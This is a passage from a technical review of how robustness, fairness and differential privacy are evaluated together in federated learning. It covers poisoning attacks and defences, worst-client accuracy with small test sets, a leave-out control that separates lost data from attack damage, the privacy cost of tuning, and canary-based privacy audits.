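A well-known attack, A Little Is Enough, hides malicious updates among honest ones. The attacker sends the honest average minus z standard deviations in every parameter. A formula sets z from the number of clients and is meant to leave enough honest clients further out than the attacker to form a majority with it. With four or six clients and one attacker, more than half of the honest clients would have to lie further out, so the formula gives z = 0 and the attacker sends the honest average itself. Malkani excluded these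 runs and added a version with z fixed at 1. A benchmark that included them would count a harmless message as an attack that every defence withstands.

Tests that use weak attacks are misleading in larger federations too. According to Khan and colleagues, about 40% of the defence papers relied on simple attacks such as random noise or wrong labels. The FUSE experiments included FLTrust, a defence that gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server computes on its own small dataset. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust kept its full accuracy of 81% against random noise and reversed updates. Its accuracy fell to 44% against an attack that keeps malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as the honest ones are to each other.

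Tests should also include attackers who know the defence. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. Khan and colleagues had attackers compute the same prediction and add a harmful change about as large as a normal prediction error. FLDetector then caught none of the attackers on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. In other settings, it also removed honest clients.

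An evaluation should let attackers tune their settings as freely as the designer does. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier tuning method because its attacker trains with the honest clients' settings and cannot adapt when those settings change. In a grid over q and ε, such an attacker might fail at some settings only because its learning rate no longer suits them.

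The defence, on the other hand, should not be given too much information, such as the exact number of attackers. In the main FUSE experiments, the server rejected up to four updates per round, and there were exactly four attackers. *BOBA* (2022) tested a different defence with wrong guesses of the number of attackers. Guessing too low ruined the model, while guessing too high hardly lowered accuracy unless the guess was extreme. In the FUSE tests, however, overestimating reduced fairness.

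Easy datasets can hide a defence's weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that a trimmed mean lost hardly any accuracy on MNIST when 20% of clients were attackers, but up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Most experiments that combine privacy noise with robust rules use MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, so they probably overstate how well the combination works on harder tasks.

### Averages that hide a ruined client

A small spread in accuracy across clients can mean that the model is equally bad for all of them, as it was with Krum in tests by Basharat and colleagues. Evaluations should therefore report the average and the worst client's accuracy alongside the spread. On Malkani's skin data, the weighted median's average accuracy was only 0.7 points below that of equal-weight averaging, but its accuracy at the worst-served centre was ten points lower.

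But the worst client's accuracy is unreliable when test sets are as small as the Swiss heart hospital's, which has 16 patients. Suppose ten hospitals each have 16 test patients and the model's true accuracy is 80% at all of them. By chance alone, the worst hospital's measured accuracy will average about 64%, and the standard deviation across hospitals will be about ten percentage points.

More training runs do not solve this, because every run tests the same 16 patients. Malkani's confidence intervals for the worst hospital in the heart data are within one point either way, but they reflect only variation between random seeds. A designer should also resample the patients and print the number of test cases next to the worst client's score. For the breast cancer data, Malkani let a region count as the worst only if at least three of its test patients had died. This rule excludes Canada, which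 has one such patient and only three pairs of patients to rank.

### Lost data or attack damage

When the largest skin centre turns malicious, accuracy falls by 11 to 13 points even under robust rules with equal weights. This centre holds more than half of the training images, and once it attacks, the federation loses its honest contribution whatever the server does, so the drop does not by itself show that the defence failed.

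Malkani separated the two effects with a leave-out control. For each attacked run there are two others, one in which all the centres are honest and one in which the attacking centre is absent. The absent centre still draws its random batch numbers, so the remaining centres train on exactly the same batches in all three runs. All runs use the same honest centres for scoring. The total change then splits into two parts:

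attacked − clean = (control − clean) + (attacked − control).

The first bracket is the loss of honest data and the second is the damage from the attack. The table shows both in percentage points when the largest skin centre attacks.

| Rule | Data loss | Attack damage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Median | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Geometric median | 7.7 | 3.3 |
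| Centred clipping | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Weighted median | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Weighted centred clipping | 15.6 | 16.1 |

Under the four robust rules with equal weights, missing data accounts for 7.5 to 10.4 points of the loss and the attack for only 2.3 to 3.8. A better defence could recover only the loss from the attack. The two weighted rules in the last rows, however, do fail. Without the control, a hospital group might discard a working defence for the same reason as a broken one.

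The split between data loss and attack damage has limits. The control run has no attacker but still defends against one, so its "data loss" includes performance lost to an unnecessary defence. Attack damage can also be negative. Multi-Krum with equal weights did 2.0 points better with the malicious centre present than absent, because the rule rejected that centre and kept another that it usually drops. The table leaves out the A Little Is Enough attack because Malkani built its malicious update from an average that includes the attacker's own honest update. This restored part of the missing data and shifted the measured damage by up to 24.9 points.

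With privacy noise, the control must also use the same noise and ε as the full federation. If a trusted server adds the same noise to the sum of three hospitals' updates as to the sum of four, the average becomes a third noisier, and this extra noise is part of the effect of losing a hospital's data.

### Benchmarks that come close

*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a joint test. Ten clients trained a model to recognise nine kinds of network attack. The clients clipped gradients and added noise for each record, and the server took the median. Up to 40% of the clients inverted their labels or sent random updates. Tory and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the lowest detection rate among the nine categories by the highest.

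At first the system failed at ε = 1, with an F1 score of 0.007. After Tory and colleagues adjusted the learning rate to the noise, the score rose to 0.738, compared with 0.954 without privacy. So most of the apparent conflict came from a badly chosen learning rate. Some of the unfairness remained, with a fairness ratio of 0.20, compared with 0.75 without privacy.

That ratio depends on very little data, because the rarest category, computer worms, has only five samples. If the model detects nearly all cases of the most common category, finding one worm gives a ratio of about 0.2, and finding two gives about 0.4. At ε = 1, the ratio rose from 0.20 to 0.41 when 40% of the clients inverted their labels, but detecting one more worm could explain all of this apparent improvement.

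The study leaves out much that a designer would need to know. All clients held similar data, so it cannot measure fairness between clients. It used no fairness reweighting, and after preliminary tests it used only one robust rule. Its attackers did not adapt to the defence.

Other benchmarks omit one of the three properties. Wasif and colleagues combined fairness weights, privacy noise and poisoning attacks, but no robust aggregation rule. They also tuned the learning rate on ordinary federated training and used it for every method. Given what Tory and colleagues found, this choice may have caused part of the accuracy loss that Wasif and colleagues attribute to privacy noise. The benchmark by Huang and colleagues covers robustness and fairness, but not differential privacy. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is a software library with robust rules, attacks and ways to make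 clients' data differ, which would handle the robustness part of a joint test. None of these benchmarks varies a fairness weight, an assumed number of attackers and a privacy budget in one grid.

### Tuning uses up privacy

Tuning the learning rate for a given ε requires several training runs on the same clients' data, and privacy loss adds up over these runs as it does over rounds. For 36 combinations with ε = 1 each, the total ε is 36 by simple addition, or about six with the square-root growth that *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) assumes.

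Special selection methods do better. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) describes one that repeats the search a random number of times and has a total privacy loss of 3ε if each run has a loss of ε. According to *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025), any such method that is even weakly useful has a total loss of at least about 2ε. A paper that tunes on private data and gives only the final run's ε therefore reports at most about half of the total.

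The privacy lost during hyperparameter search hardly matters for research on public datasets, but it does for hospitals. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) suggests splitting the privacy budget between the search and the final training in advance. For example, if the total ε is 4 and a quarter goes to the search, the search gets 1 and the final training gets 3, with δ split in the same way. A designer with suitable public data can tune on that data without using any of the budget.

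Choosing the fairest setting privately is harder than choosing the most accurate one. In the heart data, one patient can change the average accuracy over the 254 test patients by 0.4 points, but can change the Swiss hospital's accuracy by 6.25 points. With the Gaussian formula, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, publishing the average once requires noise with a standard deviation of about four points. Publishing the Swiss hospital's accuracy once requires 61 points, which makes the published figure useless for comparing settings.

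### Auditing the privacy claim

Several of the combined systems had gaps in their privacy accounting, such as missing clipping or a wrong participation rate. An empirical audit can expose such errors by attacking the system. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), which looks for mistakes in privacy software, sets out the general procedure:

1. Create a canary, an artificial record that should be easy to recognise. For user-level privacy, the canary is a whole artificial client.
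2. Train many times, and flip a coin each time to decide whether the canary takes part.
3. After each run, let an attacker guess whether it did.
4. Convert the attacker's success rate into a lower bound on ε.

The conversion follows from the definition of differential privacy. If the attacker detects the canary with probability TPR when it is present and raises a false alarm with probability FPR when it is absent, then

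ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses this formula to audit user-level privacy, but replaces the measured rates with cautious confidence limits. Suppose the attacker detects the canary in 500 of the 1,000 runs that include it and raises 50 false alarms in the 1,000 runs that don't. The measured rates give ε ≥ 2.3, and using 95% limits for each rate lowers this bound to about 2.0. A claim of ε = 1 would then almost certainly be wrong, because of a bug or an accounting error. The result would be consistent with a claim of ε = 8 but would not confirm it.

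The number of runs limits what an audit can find. With 100 runs that include a canary and 100 that don't, even an attacker that never errs can prove only that ε is at least 3.5. Newer methods place many independent canaries in a single run, as *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) explains. Audits are also weak when privacy is strict. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that better canaries gave less consistent gains at ε = 1, because the noise hides most of what the model memorises.

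An attack can have a low success rate because the model has failed to learn anything useful. This happened when Zhao and colleagues set the penalty in FinP too high, which was also when the attack they were defending against succeeded least often.

A privacy audit of a system with all three properties should let the attacker see everything the privacy guarantee covers. If clients do not trust the server, that includes every message the server receives, including any losses that clients report. The malicious clients should be active during the audit, since they can make the model depend more strongly on one record. With fairness reweighting, the canary (the client whose participation the attacker tries to detect) should be one that the model serves badly, because reweighting gives its message a larger norm and makes missing clipping easier to detect.
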